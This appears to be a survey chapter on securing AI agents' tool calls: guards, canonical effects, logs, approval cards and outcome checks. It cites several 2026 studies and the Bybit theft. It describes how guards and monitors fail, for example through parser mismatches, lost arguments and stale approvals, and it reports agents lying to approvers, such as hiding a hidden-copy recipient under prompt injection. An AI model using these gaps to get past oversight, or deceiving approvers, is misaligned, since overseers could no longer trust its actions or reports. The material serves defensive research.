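CATP did pass a related test from the start. Two actions had the same 200-character on-screen summary but differed in a part the summary omitted. The verifier rejected the substitution of one for the other because it compares complete actions rather than their summaries.

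Zhou also ran the real Claude Code and Codex programs, with a script choosing the tool calls in place of a model. In all eight cases, the agent program created the file or ran the command when CATP allowed it and did neither when CATP refused. These tests show the hook works in ordinary cases, but they don't cover every tool. A receipt still proves only what CATP decided, not that the action ran. Detecting whether the newest log entries were deleted requires a copy of the log's state stored elsewhere.

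### Cross-Interface Authorization: one effect, many routes

An agent that can use a whole computer can often do the same thing in several ways, such as deleting a document by clicking a button, typing a command, calling an application programming interface (API), running a script or using an MCP tool. A check on the button is of little use if the command can reach the same storage without one. *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) presents a design for this problem.

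They start with a list of every route, meaning a specific path from an interface to the place where the change becomes final, such as a database or a mail server. They call that place the sink. Each route has its own normalizer, which turns a request into an effect with ten fields. For the email to Dana, the fields might contain:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Principal | The office agent |
| Operation | Send a message |
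| Resource | `q3-report.pdf` |
| Recipient | `dana@example.com` |
| Fields | Subject and body |
| Quantity | 1 |
| Purpose | Share quarterly results |
| Data class | Internal |
| State key | The stored report, whose version the guard will check |
| Sink | The company's mail server |

The guard applies its policy to this effect and ignores the interface. The form resembles Faramesh's but has explicit fields for purpose and data sensitivity. If the list of permitted effects includes the purpose, a notification and a marketing email can have different permissions.

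Zhu and Wang define equivalence more narrowly than Fatmi. Let $N_r(a)$ be the effect that route $r$'s normalizer produces from request $a$, and let $\Delta_r(a, S)$ be the security-relevant change that the request makes when the system is in state $S$. Two requests on registered routes match in state $S$ if

$$N_{r_1}(a_1) = N_{r_2}(a_2) \quad \text{and} \quad \Delta_{r_1}(a_1, S) = \Delta_{r_2}(a_2, S)$$

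Including the state avoids claiming that two routes are always equivalent. For instance, a button and an API call might both delete an empty folder but behave differently when the folder contains files. The developers of each deployment have to specify which changes count as security-relevant, because the system does not work them out from the code.

#### Why permission covers only one route

When the guard approves a request, it issues a ticket for one route. An agent with a ticket for the button can't use it for the command, even if the two match. Trying to do so cancels the ticket, and the agent has to apply again on the new route.

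Zhu and Wang require a separate ticket for each route, even though the policy will give the same answer both times, because routes may parse arguments differently or have different defaults. Suppose a web page shares a document with one named person, while the command for the same job also sends a link to the whole team by default. If the normalizer overlooks that default, both requests appear to have the same effect, and a ticket valid on both routes would let approval for the web page also authorize the command. With a separate ticket, the guard at least normalizes the command by the command's own rules, and the log records the change of route as a separate event.

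A ticket can also become invalid after approval. Before the sink acts, the system normalizes the request again and checks that the user's permission has not expired and that the target has not changed since approval. If somebody has edited the report in the meantime, the agent needs a new ticket. If the sink may have acted but the system has no valid receipt, it reports the outcome as "indeterminate", since calling it a failure could lead the agent to repeat the action.

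To prevent duplicates, the system derives a key from the task and request IDs, and each key permits one completed action. A user can therefore send the same reminder on Monday and Friday as two requests, while a retry of Monday's request has no further effect. This handles repetition better than Faramesh's default rule of one run per digest, if the agent can't evade it by inventing new request IDs.

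Some harmful effects appear only when actions combine. An agent may be allowed to read a confidential document and to email an outside partner, but not to send that document to the partner. Zhu and Wang's system labels the document's content when the agent reads it. If the agent later puts that content into an outside email, the guard adds a third effect, disclosure of data, and checks it against the policy. The rule covers only this combination, so content sent another way, such as in a screenshot, would need a separate rule.

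#### What the tests covered

The test version has 12 families of effects: reading, writing and deleting documents; sending and deleting messages and inviting people to channels; creating and cancelling calendar events; opening and closing support tickets; recording a ledger entry; and granting access. Each family is available through five interfaces, which makes 60 routes.

Zhu and Wang generated 1,732 scenarios and ran each through two versions of the message-handling code. All 3,464 runs ended as they had specified, with 2,312 refusals, 960 completed actions, and 192 actions completed after the agent changed routes and obtained a new ticket.

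Zhu and Wang also calculated how simpler guards would perform on the same scenarios. A guard on the graphical interface alone would handle 576 of the 1,732 correctly, or 33%. One shared policy based on canonical effects would raise that to 1,440, or 83%. The remaining 292 scenarios involved a change of route, a change in the system's state or a forbidden combination of actions, which a canonical form alone does not address. The percentages show what each part of the design adds, but they don't predict results in real use because they depend on the mix of scenarios Zhu and Wang chose.

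The tests also left out the hardest part of normalization, which is working out an effect from a mouse click or a line of shell code. CATP's adapter lost the argument boundaries at this step. The normalizers in the tests received structured requests with all ten fields already filled in. They checked that the fields were present and that the operation and the sink were right for the route.

Each of the three systems has been tested only by its own authors, and all three papers rely mostly on synthetic requests. Fatmi and Zhou each wrote their paper alone. Zhou published CATP's source code, so others can repeat the `printf` test, but Zhu and Wang keep their program, scenarios and results private.

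#### The premises of the proofs

Zhu and Wang prove that every change made through a registered sink has a registered route and was permitted at the moment it happened. The proof rests on nine premises:

| Premise | In plain words |
|---|---|
| A1 | The list of routes matches what the deployed system can really do. |
| A2 | The program that checks the list accepts only a valid one. |
| A3 | Each normalizer produces the request's true effect, and the sink makes exactly that change. |
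| A4 | Identities, permissions, system state and time come from authoritative sources. |
| A5 | Labels on data and the IDs of tasks and requests survive a change of interface. |
| A6 | The policy gives the same answer for the same effect and state, whatever the interface. |
| A7 | The final check, the use of the ticket and the change itself happen as one indivisible step. |
| A8 | Every change leaves an accurate internal receipt, even if nobody outside receives it. |
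| A9 | The encoding is unambiguous, and nobody can forge the digests or the proofs of origin. |

Several of these requirements are familiar in engineering. Databases, for example, have long offered the kind of indivisible steps A7 requires. A1 and A3 are harder to establish because they concern the whole deployed system and the meaning of every request.

A3 assumes that the canonicalizer meets Fatmi's requirement. An adapter that merges two argument lists violates A3, so the proof guarantees nothing about those commands. Zhu and Wang cite Zhou's finding as a reason to test normalizers separately. They made 720 faulty requests by leaving out a field, naming the wrong handler or giving the wrong type of action, and their normalizers rejected all of them. This is good evidence that the normalizers catch incomplete or misdirected requests, but not that they assign the right meaning to complete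 ones.

A1 fails if the list omits a route. Someone may install a new plug-in, or an agent with an unrestricted shell may write a program that contacts the database directly. Zhu and Wang handle a newly discovered route by issuing a new version of the list, which cancels all outstanding tickets. This doesn't undo anything an agent already did through the missing route.

They do not claim to decide whether arbitrary programs are equivalent or to give meaning to free-form shell commands. They advise giving the agent specific operations with typed arguments instead of a shell, or else excluding the shell from the guarantee. An operation such as `delete_file`, which takes one path, has few enough variations that its developers can define when two calls are equivalent and test that definition. Fifty such operations might be enough for an office agent. A coding agent would be much harder to cover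 because it needs to run programs it has just written, and no list made in advance can include their effects.

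## When the check, the execution and the log describe different actions

A guard decides on a tool call as its own code reads it, and the log usually stores that reading. Both can be correct while the executor does something else. Let $b$ be the bytes of a call, $g(b)$ the action that the guard reads in them and $e(b)$ the action that the executor carries out. The guard approves $g(b)$, so its approval covers what happened only if

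$$g(b) \sim e(b)$$

where $\sim$ means "has the same effect". An ordinary log entry contains only $g(b)$, so nobody can check the condition from the entry alone, even if it is signed.

*One Policy, Four Interception Points* (Shaw, 2026) separates three causes of such failures. The code that converts an action into a query for the guard can lose or change part of the action. A component can receive the right decision but act on it wrongly, such as by forwarding a call the guard denied. All the checks can also share an error, so comparing them does not reveal it. In the log for Dana's email, a lost recipient would show up as a missing name, but only to someone who knew to look for it. If a component ignored a denial, the log would show the denial followed by a delivered message. If the same rule were wrong in every check, the log entry would look normal.

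### One policy in four places

A company may have to check its agents' calls in several places, because it doesn't control all of the agents' code. Oathpost, a guard system that Shaw built, can check a call in the agent's own code, in a gateway in front of an MCP server, in a proxy on the agent's network path, or in a coding agent's hook. In all four places, Oathpost's code sends a description of the call to one decision service. The service applies the policy, adds an entry to a hash-chained log and returns its decision.

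Other systems keep a separate copy of the policy in each place. *From Inference Routing to Agent Orchestration* (2026) illustrates the danger with an example in which three teams each maintain a copy and a threshold is changed in only two of the copies. It proposes generating all the copies from one source file. Oathpost has only one policy, so a disagreement between its four places would have to come from the code around the decision service.

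Shaw looked for disagreements by sending the same cases through all four checking points. Oathpost's test suite supplied 180 cases, and Shaw generated another 1,360 by combining the policy's rules with unusual inputs. A recorder between each checking point and the decision service saved the exact question and answer, and a stand-in for the real tool tracked whether it ran. The test therefore didn't rely on any component's own record of what it had done.

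Shaw used the check in the agent's own code as the baseline and compared eight parts of each outcome, including the decision, the result of every rule and any changes the policy made to the arguments. The checks in the other three places matched the baseline in all 1,865 comparisons, and each call compared had exactly one matching entry in the log.

| Place of the check | Cases compared | Cases it could not carry | Of these, due to test configuration | No decision | Median time |
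|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP gateway | 345 | 1,195 | 878 | 0 | 91.8 ms |
| Network proxy | 1,173 | 367 | 0 | 0 | 54.7 ms |
| Coding-agent hook | 347 | 1,188 | 857 | 5 | 43.9 ms |

The baseline took 39.5 milliseconds. Shaw measured the times on one laptop with a separate set of 77 cases.

The agreement is less surprising than the number of comparisons suggests, since the same service should return the same answer to the same query. Shaw mainly tested whether each place sends the right query. The table also shows that the hook could not carry 77% of the 1,540 cases, so the study did not test whether the hook would have agreed on those.

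Most of that gap comes from the way Shaw set up the tests. More than half of the cases concern the destination of a call, such as a network address, and the test program for the hook never supplied one. For rules about arguments, the hook reached a decision in 261 of 266 cases and the gateway in all of them. The 77% therefore depends on this mix of cases, and a different test program could lower it considerably. The proxy's gaps, however, are real limits. For example, a web request has no field for the chain of agents that delegated a task.

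If a call reaches the decision service without a destination, Oathpost marks the destination rules as "not applicable" and can allow the call, even when the policy lists the only permitted hosts. An operator who puts such a list behind an MCP gateway but hasn't configured the gateway to find each tool's destination therefore has no control over destinations. The log shows that the rule didn't apply, but someone has to notice that entry. Shaw recommends checking that each rule can take effect everywhere the policy is used.

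### Five calls without a decision

The five cases in the hook's row came from a defect. The hook measured the size of the call's input before querying the decision service, and this measurement failed on certain values that the service accepts. The hook treated every failure as an oversized input and never requested a decision. In the other three places, the service denied the same calls and recorded the denials.

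In sessions set to refuse a call when no decision is available, the hook refused these calls, gave the wrong reason and logged no decision. In sessions with Oathpost's default setting, it gave the coding agent no verdict and only added one to a count of missing records. The coding agent's own permission checks would then determine whether the call ran, but Shaw did not test the hook with a real coding agent.

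The policy and the decision service were correct, but the hook applied its own incorrect check of what the service would accept. Shaw advises developers to look first at checks of this kind, which run before the guard is consulted, and operators to refuse calls whenever a decision is missing. The hook should also write a log entry when it refuses a call itself, because without one an auditor can't tell a refused call from one that ran unrecorded.

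### Lost arguments and changed results

Suppose a gateway loses the name of the attachment when it describes Dana's email to the guard, and the policy looks only at the recipient. The guard allows the email, as it would have done anyway. If $x$ is the call, $t$ the gateway's translation and $D$ the guard's decision, then

$$D(t(x)) = D(x) \quad \text{although} \quad t(x) \neq x$$

A test that compares decisions does not detect a fault here, but the log describes an email without an attachment. If the company later adds a rule about attachments, the guard will not be able to apply it.

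To see how often this happens, Shaw removed the arguments from calls on their way to the decision service. Comparing outcomes exposed 120 of the 217 faults. The other 97 were visible only when the tests compared the request the service received with the call the agent made. A test suite that checks only "allowed" and "denied" can therefore pass a translator that is losing data. The faults were artificial and came from a list included with Oathpost's own tests, so 97 in 217 is not an estimate for working systems.

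Shaw also made 149 small changes to the source code of the gateway, the proxy and the hook, one at a time. The standard tests missed 73 of them, although some of those made no difference to how the program behaves. In both the gateway and the proxy, the tests missed a change that deleted the field recording on whose authority an agent acts, which is among the most important fields in the log for an auditor. Some of the generated cases set that field and exposed the deletion.

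Tool results can also change on their way back to the agent. In *Localizing Post-Wire Semantic Changes in MCP Agent Frameworks*, Patodiya (2026) passed 18 prepared MCP results through four agent frameworks and checked what a program at the other end could still read. Patodiya found 13 distinct divergences in structured values, error signals and content such as images or links. Only Google's framework met all the main requirements.

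Whether such a change does harm depends on the program that reads the result. Most of the failures with images and links in OpenAI's framework disappear if that program treats a missing optional field as empty. A lost error signal is more worrying, because an agent might report an email as sent when the mail server had refused it. Patodiya did not test how models react. Still, an auditor who wants to know why an agent took its next step needs the result the model received, and the tool server's log has only the result the server sent.

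### Errors that every check shares

Oathpost's decision service evaluates each request with two separately written engines, one in Python and one in Rego, a policy language. If the engines disagree about which rules a call breaks, the service gives no decision. Shaw tested this safeguard by making 350 small changes to the engines and their shared code. In 228 of the 343 changed versions that loaded, the engines disagreed on at least one case, so the service would have given no decision instead of a wrong one.

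The safeguard can't detect an error that affects both engines in the same way. For instance, they share the code that cleans up file paths and network addresses, and a mistake there can change both answers identically. Five changes of this kind were detected only because a person had written down the expected decision in advance. Seven others affected only the policy's edits to arguments, such as removing an access key before a call goes out. The service takes those edits from the Python engine without comparing them, so it would have answered as usual. In all, 86 changes escaped every test, although an unknown number were harmless.

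Records can match and still be wrong if they share a source. In CATP, the guard, the log and the receipt all start from one adapter's output, so they matched even where the adapter had merged different argument lists. An auditor who finds the same digest in three places should check whether each program read the original call independently.

Shaw's study uses synthetic cases and covers a single system, and the same person designed the system, the tests and the faults. Shaw has released the raw results, so others can recompute the figures, but they can't repeat the experiments until Shaw publishes Oathpost's source code, which he plans to do when the product is released. The method would apply to other guards more readily than the figures would.

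### From the decision to the action

A correct decision is useful only if the next component applies it to the same action. One of Shaw's altered hooks returned the agent's original arguments instead of the ones the policy had changed, and only comparing the records exposed this. Zhou ran into a similar problem by accident while testing CATP. A wrapper program captured the guard's answer for a log and passed it on only after the guard had exited. Codex reads the answer while the guard is still running, so the logging caused it to miss the denial. Passing on each byte as it arrives avoids the problem.

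Language models can introduce small changes when they pass an action along. *Deny Without Disabling* (2026), a study of permissions in multi-agent systems, describes a coordinating model that wrote out the right action and correctly reported that the policy allowed it, but then selected an action with an extra period in the object's name. The surrounding program compared five fields of the selected action with those of the registered action and refused to run the selected one.

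A name with an extra period can belong to a different file, and the program could not determine that the period was a mistake.

An approval can also go out of date before the action runs. *Beyond Policy Engines* (2026) points out that a component may use an approval after the policy or the exact target has changed. The approval was correct when the guard gave it, and the log entry will still look correct. One defense is to tie each approval to a single call. *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing agents' permissions, has an optional feature that runs a protected call only if an unused permit matches its exact operation and arguments. The call uses up the permit even if the tool then fails, so a retry needs a new approval.

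### The same action as a tool call, code or a shell command

The guards discussed so far are programs with fixed rules. But many guards are language models, and their verdicts can depend on how an action is written, even when no information is missing. This matters for coding agents, which often act by running Python code or shell commands instead of calling a specific tool.

In *ToolRosetta*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) measured the effect with eleven guards. They took existing test cases in which an agent proposes a JSON tool call and used a program to rewrite each call as a line of Python and as a shell command. The program then parsed each new version and kept it only if the tool and arguments were exactly the same. The user's request, the earlier steps and the "safe" or "unsafe" label stayed the same. They also made trivial changes, such as adding spaces, to measure how much the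 verdicts vary in response to changes that shouldn't matter.

One set of cases came from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which hidden instructions try to lead agents astray. It supplied 868 harmless and 352 unsafe actions. The table gives the share of harmless actions that seven of the guards blocked, and the rise in that share for the shell version:

| Guard | Harmless actions blocked as JSON | Rise as shell command (percentage points) |
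|---|---|---|
| Safiron | 16% | 47.1 |
| AgentDoG | 63% | 29.8 |
| ShieldAgent | 40% | 26.8 |
| TS-Guard | 8% | 21.2 |
| StepGuard | 4% | 0.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8% | 2.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0.0 |

The top five are small models built for guarding agents. Four of them flagged actions much more often when the actions were written as shell commands, and Python code had a smaller effect on all four. The other two models are general-purpose and hardly changed. TS-Guard blocked 196 harmless actions that it had previously let through. It also caught more unsafe actions, but its overall accuracy fell. On another set of cases, from Agent Security Bench, the share of actions TS-Guard flagged rose even more, by 37.8 points.

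Safiron, AgentDoG and ShieldAgent judge plans or whole histories rather than single actions, and they did poorly on these cases even in JSON. The fairest comparison is between TS-Guard and StepGuard, which both judge one step at a time, and only TS-Guard's behavior changed. Demirkiran and Ernstberger say that five guards are too few to identify what causes the difference. A guard's score on JSON calls doesn't predict how it will behave when it checks a coding agent's actions.

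Most of these errors are false alarms, which are safer than missed attacks, but people who see constant false alarms may start approving everything or switch the guard off. The errors also make the log harder to interpret. A command logged as "blocked" may have been blocked for its wording rather than for what it would have done, and an auditor can tell only if the log contains the text the guard read.

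That text often includes the agent's explanation of what it is about to do. When the researchers removed the explanation, AgentDoG changed its verdict on 12.5% more of the AgentDojo actions than it did after a trivial change, and Claude Sonnet 5 blocked fewer harmless ones. Recorders such as the Agent Flight Recorder leave out the model's reasoning for good practical reasons, but if the guard read that reasoning, nobody can repeat its decision from the record. A designer could keep the reasoning out of the guard's input too, though some guards would then judge differently.

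Demirkiran and Ernstberger's fix is a parser of about forty lines that converts the code or command back into the original tool call before the guard checks it. The parser removes the effect completely for their rewritten calls, because the program that rewrote them is reversible. It would not work for arbitrary code that an agent writes, which may contain loops, variables and calls to other programs.

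*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) proposes a stricter rule for ordinary shell commands, under which software should let a command run without asking a person only if it can read the command exactly as the shell will. Joshi lists this as an open problem and reports that Crewroom, the desktop program that much of the paper is based on, does not yet meet it.

### Parsing a tool call once

Even an ordinary JSON tool call may pass through several parsers, and in 2026 this caused flaws in widely used agent software. *MCP Go SDK Vulnerable to Improper Handling of Case Sensitivity* (CVE Program, 2026; CVE-2026-27896) reports that the MCP library for Go ignored letter case in field names, contrary to the protocol's message format, until version 1.3.1 introduced a case-sensitive decoder. *Envoy AI Proxy* (GitHub, 2026; GHSA-4gph-2hhr-5mwg) reports that Envoy AI Gateway also ignored case when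 matching names, then forwarded its own rewritten version of the message. Version 0.6.0 fixes this. More generally, *Oops!... I Parsed It Again* (Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz, 2026) finds that a guard and an executor can interpret the same call differently while the log records only the interpretation the guard approved.

Their remedy is to parse each call completely and only once, keep only the fields that the tool's approved definition lists, and give the resulting object to the executor in place of the original message. In outline:

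```python
call = parse_strictly(message)       # the only parse
decision = guard(call)
log_decision(call, decision)         # before anything runs
if decision.allowed:
    log_result(call, execute(call))  # the same object
```

The guard, the executor and the log now all work from `call`, so $g(b)$ and $e(b)$ are the same by construction, provided the executor never parses `message` again.

The sketch assumes that everything runs in one program. If the executor is on another machine, the guard has to write the call out again and send it. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz seal the checked call together with its ID, so the executor can detect any change on the way. Their design let through none of the 7,412 inputs they made to test it.

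The executor still has to parse the sealed text, but the text now comes from the guard's own serializer, which writes each field once. Very large numbers remain a risk unless the guard writes them as strings.

Many companies use third-party MCP servers and can't make them accept sealed calls. Their guard can at least send the server a message rebuilt from the checked object. The Envoy flaw shows why the guard has to parse the original message strictly before rebuilding it. If a gateway misreads a message and then rewrites it, the server receives a valid call that nobody approved, and even a strict server can't detect the error.

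MCP now puts parts of each call in two places. Under the July 28 revision, a client that sends a tool call over the web must repeat the tool's name in a header, a labelled line before the message (Model Context Protocol, 2026). This lets network equipment route or limit calls without parsing the JSON, but a gateway could base its decision on the header while the server acts on the message.

The Model Context Protocol therefore requires any server that processes the message to reject a call if the two don't match, because components might otherwise rely on "different sources of truth". Older versions don't require this, so a gateway that enforces a policy by reading headers should check the version first and refuse calls that use an older one.

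## Approvals: what the person saw and what ran

When a guard asks a person to approve a tool call, the text on the screen is another representation of the action, and usually the only one that person reads. If the application takes this text from the agent's own summary, the approver may decide on something other than the actual call, even when every parser produces the same result for it. A log entry with `"approved_by": "m.okafor"` does not show what M. Okafor saw.

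### What you see is what you sign

Engineers who work on digital signatures use "what you see is what you sign" to mean that a screen must show the signer exactly what the signature will cover. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) explain in *Approve What, Exactly?* that this requirement fails whenever someone who would gain from a mismatch controls the display. The usual remedy is to let only trusted code handle the data on its way to the screen. In an agent system, the agent is the party to distrust, because a web page or an email may have misled it. The agent also often writes in the same chat window or terminal where the user approves its actions.

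The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) sets a rule of this kind for the codes with which customers confirm online payments. The bank must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee. The code must be specific to both, and a change to either must invalidate it. This requirement is known as dynamic linking. The bank must also protect the information on the payer's screen from tampering, and it may accept each code only once. Banks can choose the technology, and the recitals in the Official Journal of the European Union (2018) mention one-time passwords and digital signatures as possibilities.

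If a confirmation code depends on the amount and the payee, a code for a €250 payment to a plumber doesn't work for a payment of €2,500 or for another account. A code that depends only on the time of day works for any payment, so a thief who obtains it can choose the amount and the payee.

For a batch of payments, such as a month's salaries, the rule requires the code to be specific to the total and the payees. As written, it doesn't require the code to depend on how much each payee receives, so one code could fit two different ways of dividing the money. Showing the payer every detail would also be difficult. A batch might contain thousands of account numbers, according to a question submitted to the European Banking Authority, and few payers would read them all.

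An agent's action often has more details that matter than a payment does. In one of Kodathala and colleagues' simulations, 20% of attacks got through when the screen showed only the payee and the amount, compared with 6% when it showed the whole action. The smaller display could not show an extra recipient or a changed message.

### The Bybit theft

On or about February 21, 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to North Korea. Bybit's signers were in much the same position as a person who approves an agent's action, although the case did not involve AI.

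Bybit was making a routine transfer from a cold wallet, which stays offline, to one connected to the internet. Several people had to sign the transfer, and the attackers had altered the web interface they used, which came from an outside company, Safe{Wallet}. According to the MSMT, a group of eleven governments that monitors sanctions on North Korea, the signers appeared to be approving a routine internal transfer but approved a request to hand over control of the cold wallet. Bybit (2025) reported the same day that the attack had "masked the signing interface".

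The signatures were genuine, so checking them would not have exposed the theft. Requiring several signers gave less protection than it seemed to, because they all relied on the same software to describe the transaction. They could also have checked the hardware device used for signing, but according to Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, they approved the request without verifying its full details there. However, a separate device helps only if it shows those details in a form people can understand and they take the time to compare them with the software's description.

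### Effect-bound approval

Kodathala and colleagues set two conditions for an approval that protects an agent's action. A compromised agent must not be able to produce the approval, and the approval must commit to exactly the action that runs. To meet them, they built a gateway called Agent Step-Up (ASU), which bases the screen, the signature and the execution on a single canonical form of the call. For the email to Dana, it would work as follows:

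1. The agent sends the call to the gateway, which runs on a separate machine. It may add an explanation.
2. The gateway turns the call into a descriptor that contains the tool, the type of effect, the arguments, every recipient, and the user and session. It leaves out the agent's explanation and refuses any argument that the tool's definition doesn't list.
3. It writes the descriptor as canonical JSON under JCS, computes the SHA-256 digest and applies its policy. If the policy calls for approval, it stores the descriptor and gives the agent only a reference number.
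4. The user opens an approval page on a phone. The gateway sends the page directly to the phone and builds the card on it from the descriptor.
5. If the user approves, the phone signs a value that depends on the digest. It uses a passkey, a private key registered with the gateway.
6. The gateway verifies the signature. When the agent returns with the reference number, the gateway marks the approval as used and runs the stored call. If the agent sends the arguments again and they differ, the gateway refuses.

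If $x$ is the descriptor, the digest $h$ and the value $q$ that the phone receives for signing are

$$h = \mathrm{SHA256}(\mathrm{JCS}(x)) \quad \text{and} \quad q = \mathrm{SHA256}(\mathrm{JCS}(\{\text{label}, h, \text{id}, \text{nonce}, g\}))$$

The label identifies the type of message, the id is the reference number, and the nonce is a value that the gateway uses only once. If the user grants a standing permission, $g$ is its digest.

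The card for Dana's email might look like this:

```
Send email to: "dana@example.com"
Subject:       "Quarterly report"
Attachment:    "/reports/q3-report.pdf"
[+] Agent's explanation (untrusted)
```

This card includes the recipient's address, whereas one that reads "Send 'Quarterly report' to Dana" gives only a name. Its title lists every recipient, and the gateway replaces invisible characters with visible codes. The agent's explanation stays collapsed until the user opens it.

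Even with a good card, if an approval covers only a session, the arguments can change after the user has agreed to them. Running the stored call prevents this. In the simulations, such changes succeeded every time against session approvals and never against ASU. ASU's design rules them out, so this result mainly confirms that the code works as intended.

Kodathala and colleagues also used Tamarin, a program for analyzing security protocols, to prove that an action runs only if the user approved it. The proof relies on three assumptions:

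- The user decides from the trusted part of the card, not from the agent's explanation.
- Nobody but the user can register the user's first passkey.
- The approval page shows the card that matches the value it asks the phone to sign.

When any one of these assumptions was removed, Tamarin found a way for an unapproved action to run. The third assumption is necessary because a passkey signs a value without displaying it, so the phone can't detect that a page is showing the wrong card. Bybit's signers depended on a similar assumption about Safe{Wallet}'s interface.

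### Approval in ten agent runtimes

To see what developers get by default, Kodathala and colleagues audited ten runtimes, the software packages that run agents and their tools. They ran nine with a stand-in for the model and reviewed the tenth, OpenClaw, from its released code. For eight of the ten, they could measure whether the action can change after approval:

| Runtime | Does the approved action stay fixed? |
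|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK, MCP Python SDK, AutoGen's code-approval gate | Yes |
| Google ADK | Yes, unless someone can write to the stored session |
| LangGraph, Agno, Pydantic AI, CrewAI's tool hook | No |
| OpenClaw | Not measured; partly, according to the code review |
| smolagents | Has no built-in approval |

LangGraph and Agno run whatever arguments are in the saved state when the agent resumes. Pydantic AI takes the arguments from a message history that the caller supplies. In CrewAI, a later hook can change arguments that an earlier hook approved, which the audit rates as a low-severity gap. Keeping a copy of the approved call and running that copy would fix all four.

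An earlier report listed Agno as affected up to version 3.0.9. Kodathala and colleagues found that in version 3.1.3, the latest they tested, the action could still change after approval.

None of the ten runtimes produced an approval record that a third party could verify. They store an approval as an unsigned flag or a true-or-false value. This finding comes from reading the runtimes' interfaces, whereas the results in the table's first three rows come from experiments. In five runtimes, an action approved once could also run twice if someone restored an earlier saved state.

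These are the runtimes' standard features, and a careful developer can add better ones. The audit also left out the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Cursor because they are proprietary.

### Language models as approvers

Some agent products send approval requests to a language model instead of a person. Kodathala and colleagues tested 15 models from nine vendors on 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests that resembled attacks. Each model judged every request from the agent's description alone, from the trusted card with the agent's explanation, and from the card without it.

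The models caught 30% of the attacks when they saw the agent's description and 98% when they saw the card. Every model did better with the card. The worst model went from 13% to 90%, and the best score with the description alone was 52%. In one case, the agent's description of an email left out a hidden copy to an outside address. All 15 models approved the email when they saw the description and refused it when they saw the card.

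The card didn't necessarily make the models more careful. An approver can't notice an extra recipient that the description leaves out. One attack and one harmless request had identical descriptions, so no approver could have told them apart. The 0.30 mostly measures how often the wording of a false description reveals that it is false.

With the card, the models also refused 16% of the harmless near misses, though they had refused none from the description alone. In 88 of these 103 refusals, the models objected to placeholder text used in place of real message bodies. Without those 88 refusals, the rate would be about 2%. The 16% is probably too high for real messages, but 11 handmade requests are too few to estimate the true rate. The placeholders explain little of the improvement in catching attacks, because the catch rate would be 0.92 even if every attack refusal that mentioned a placeholder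 counted as a miss.

Kodathala and colleagues simulated the human approvers and chose their habits and error rates themselves. They replayed 609 combinations of tasks and attacks from AgentDojo, with the agent lying about what it was doing. A simulated approver who compared the card with the task let 3% of the attacks through. When the approver instead believed any explanation the agent showed, 54% of the attacks succeeded with either the card or the agent's own description. Removing the explanation reduced this to 5%. The explanation made almost no difference for the language models. Nobody knows which of these approvers real users would resemble, so leaving the explanation off the card seems safer.

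Approving actions on a phone had no measurable benefit over using a trusted card on the agent's own computer. The card did just as well in 137 of 140 comparisons, and the other three differed only because the phone version had a button for allowing similar actions. However, no experiment gave the attacker control of the computer's display, and protecting against that is the main reason to use a second device. The phone also provides a signature that outsiders can verify.

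### Checking the request as it leaves

ASU's gateway carries out the action itself. A browser agent clicks buttons on pages that other people control, and a page can change a form between the approval and the submission. *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) presents a browser that checks for such changes.

Before the agent sends, pays for or deletes anything, the browser reads the destination, recipient, amount and any uploaded file from the form itself, not from the button's label, which the page's author can word in any way. It displays these details on an approval card in its own interface, where the page can't alter them, and makes "Deny" the most prominent button. The card warns the user about an outside recipient or an amount that wasn't in the user's instructions, and about any such action when the user had asked only for information. When the form is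 submitted, the browser compares the recipient and amount in the outgoing request with the approved ones and stops the request if they differ.

Irshad and colleagues tested the browser on 24 local web pages, 13 with attacks and 11 with legitimate tasks:

| Approval | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 80% |
| Confirmation that repeats the button's label | 72% | 77% |
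| Verifiable Action Card | 0% | 78% |

The card never led to the refusal of a legitimate action, so the unfinished tasks had other causes. The human was again simulated and refused every action that the card marked as high risk. The 0% therefore shows that the software detected all the attacks in the set, but not that people would heed the warnings.

The final check compares far less than ASU's digest covers. If a page replaced an attachment after the approval, the recipient and amount would still match. Irshad and colleagues write that the comparison reduces amounts to their digits. If the code does this by deleting every other character, 20.00 and 2000 would match. Parsing each amount as a decimal number with a currency would avoid this problem, and comparing a digest of the whole request would detect a replaced attachment.

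### Checking the lasting outcome

Even when the approved request runs unchanged, it can have effects that nobody approved. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) gives the example of a company that approves changing invoice 4711 from "pending" to "paid". The agent sends the right command, and the database reports success. But the database also automatically runs a rule, called a trigger, that creates a notification the company didn't approve. Neither ASU nor the Verifiable Action Card would detect this, because the request matches the approval.

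Zhang and colleagues' system, EffectMatch, compares lasting changes instead of requests. The application, not the agent, lists the permitted changes in advance. EffectMatch then runs the command inside a database transaction, which keeps the changes provisional until the system commits them. It records every write to the tables it covers, including the trigger's, and compares the observed changes $E$ with the approved changes $A$:

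$$\text{outcome} = \begin{cases} \text{exact} & \text{if } E \text{ is complete and } E = A \\ \text{diverged} & \text{if } E \text{ is complete and } E \neq A \\ \text{indeterminate} & \text{if } E \text{ may be incomplete} \end{cases}$$

It commits only an exact outcome. For invoice 4711, it would undo both the payment status and the notification. It also saves the decision, so a later step, such as reconciling the accounts, doesn't start from a payment the database never recorded.

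Zhang and colleagues ran 206 public tasks from shopping, customer support and travel three times each. EffectMatch kept all 618 correct results. They then omitted or repeated one of the agent's writes. Without a check, omitting a write led to a wrong result being saved in 354 of 618 runs, and repeating one did so in 138. With EffectMatch, no run saved a wrong result.

For these tasks, the approved outcome was a saved result from an earlier clean run. A company would have to describe the right outcome before the action runs, which is harder. Zhang and colleagues did this for 15 tasks, using only the request, the initial data and the business rules. EffectMatch rejected all 144 wrong outcomes in that set, but committed all of them when they switched off the comparison. Writing such descriptions for every tool would probably be a bigger burden for a company than running the checks, which added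 a median of about one millisecond in local tests on 18 of the tasks.

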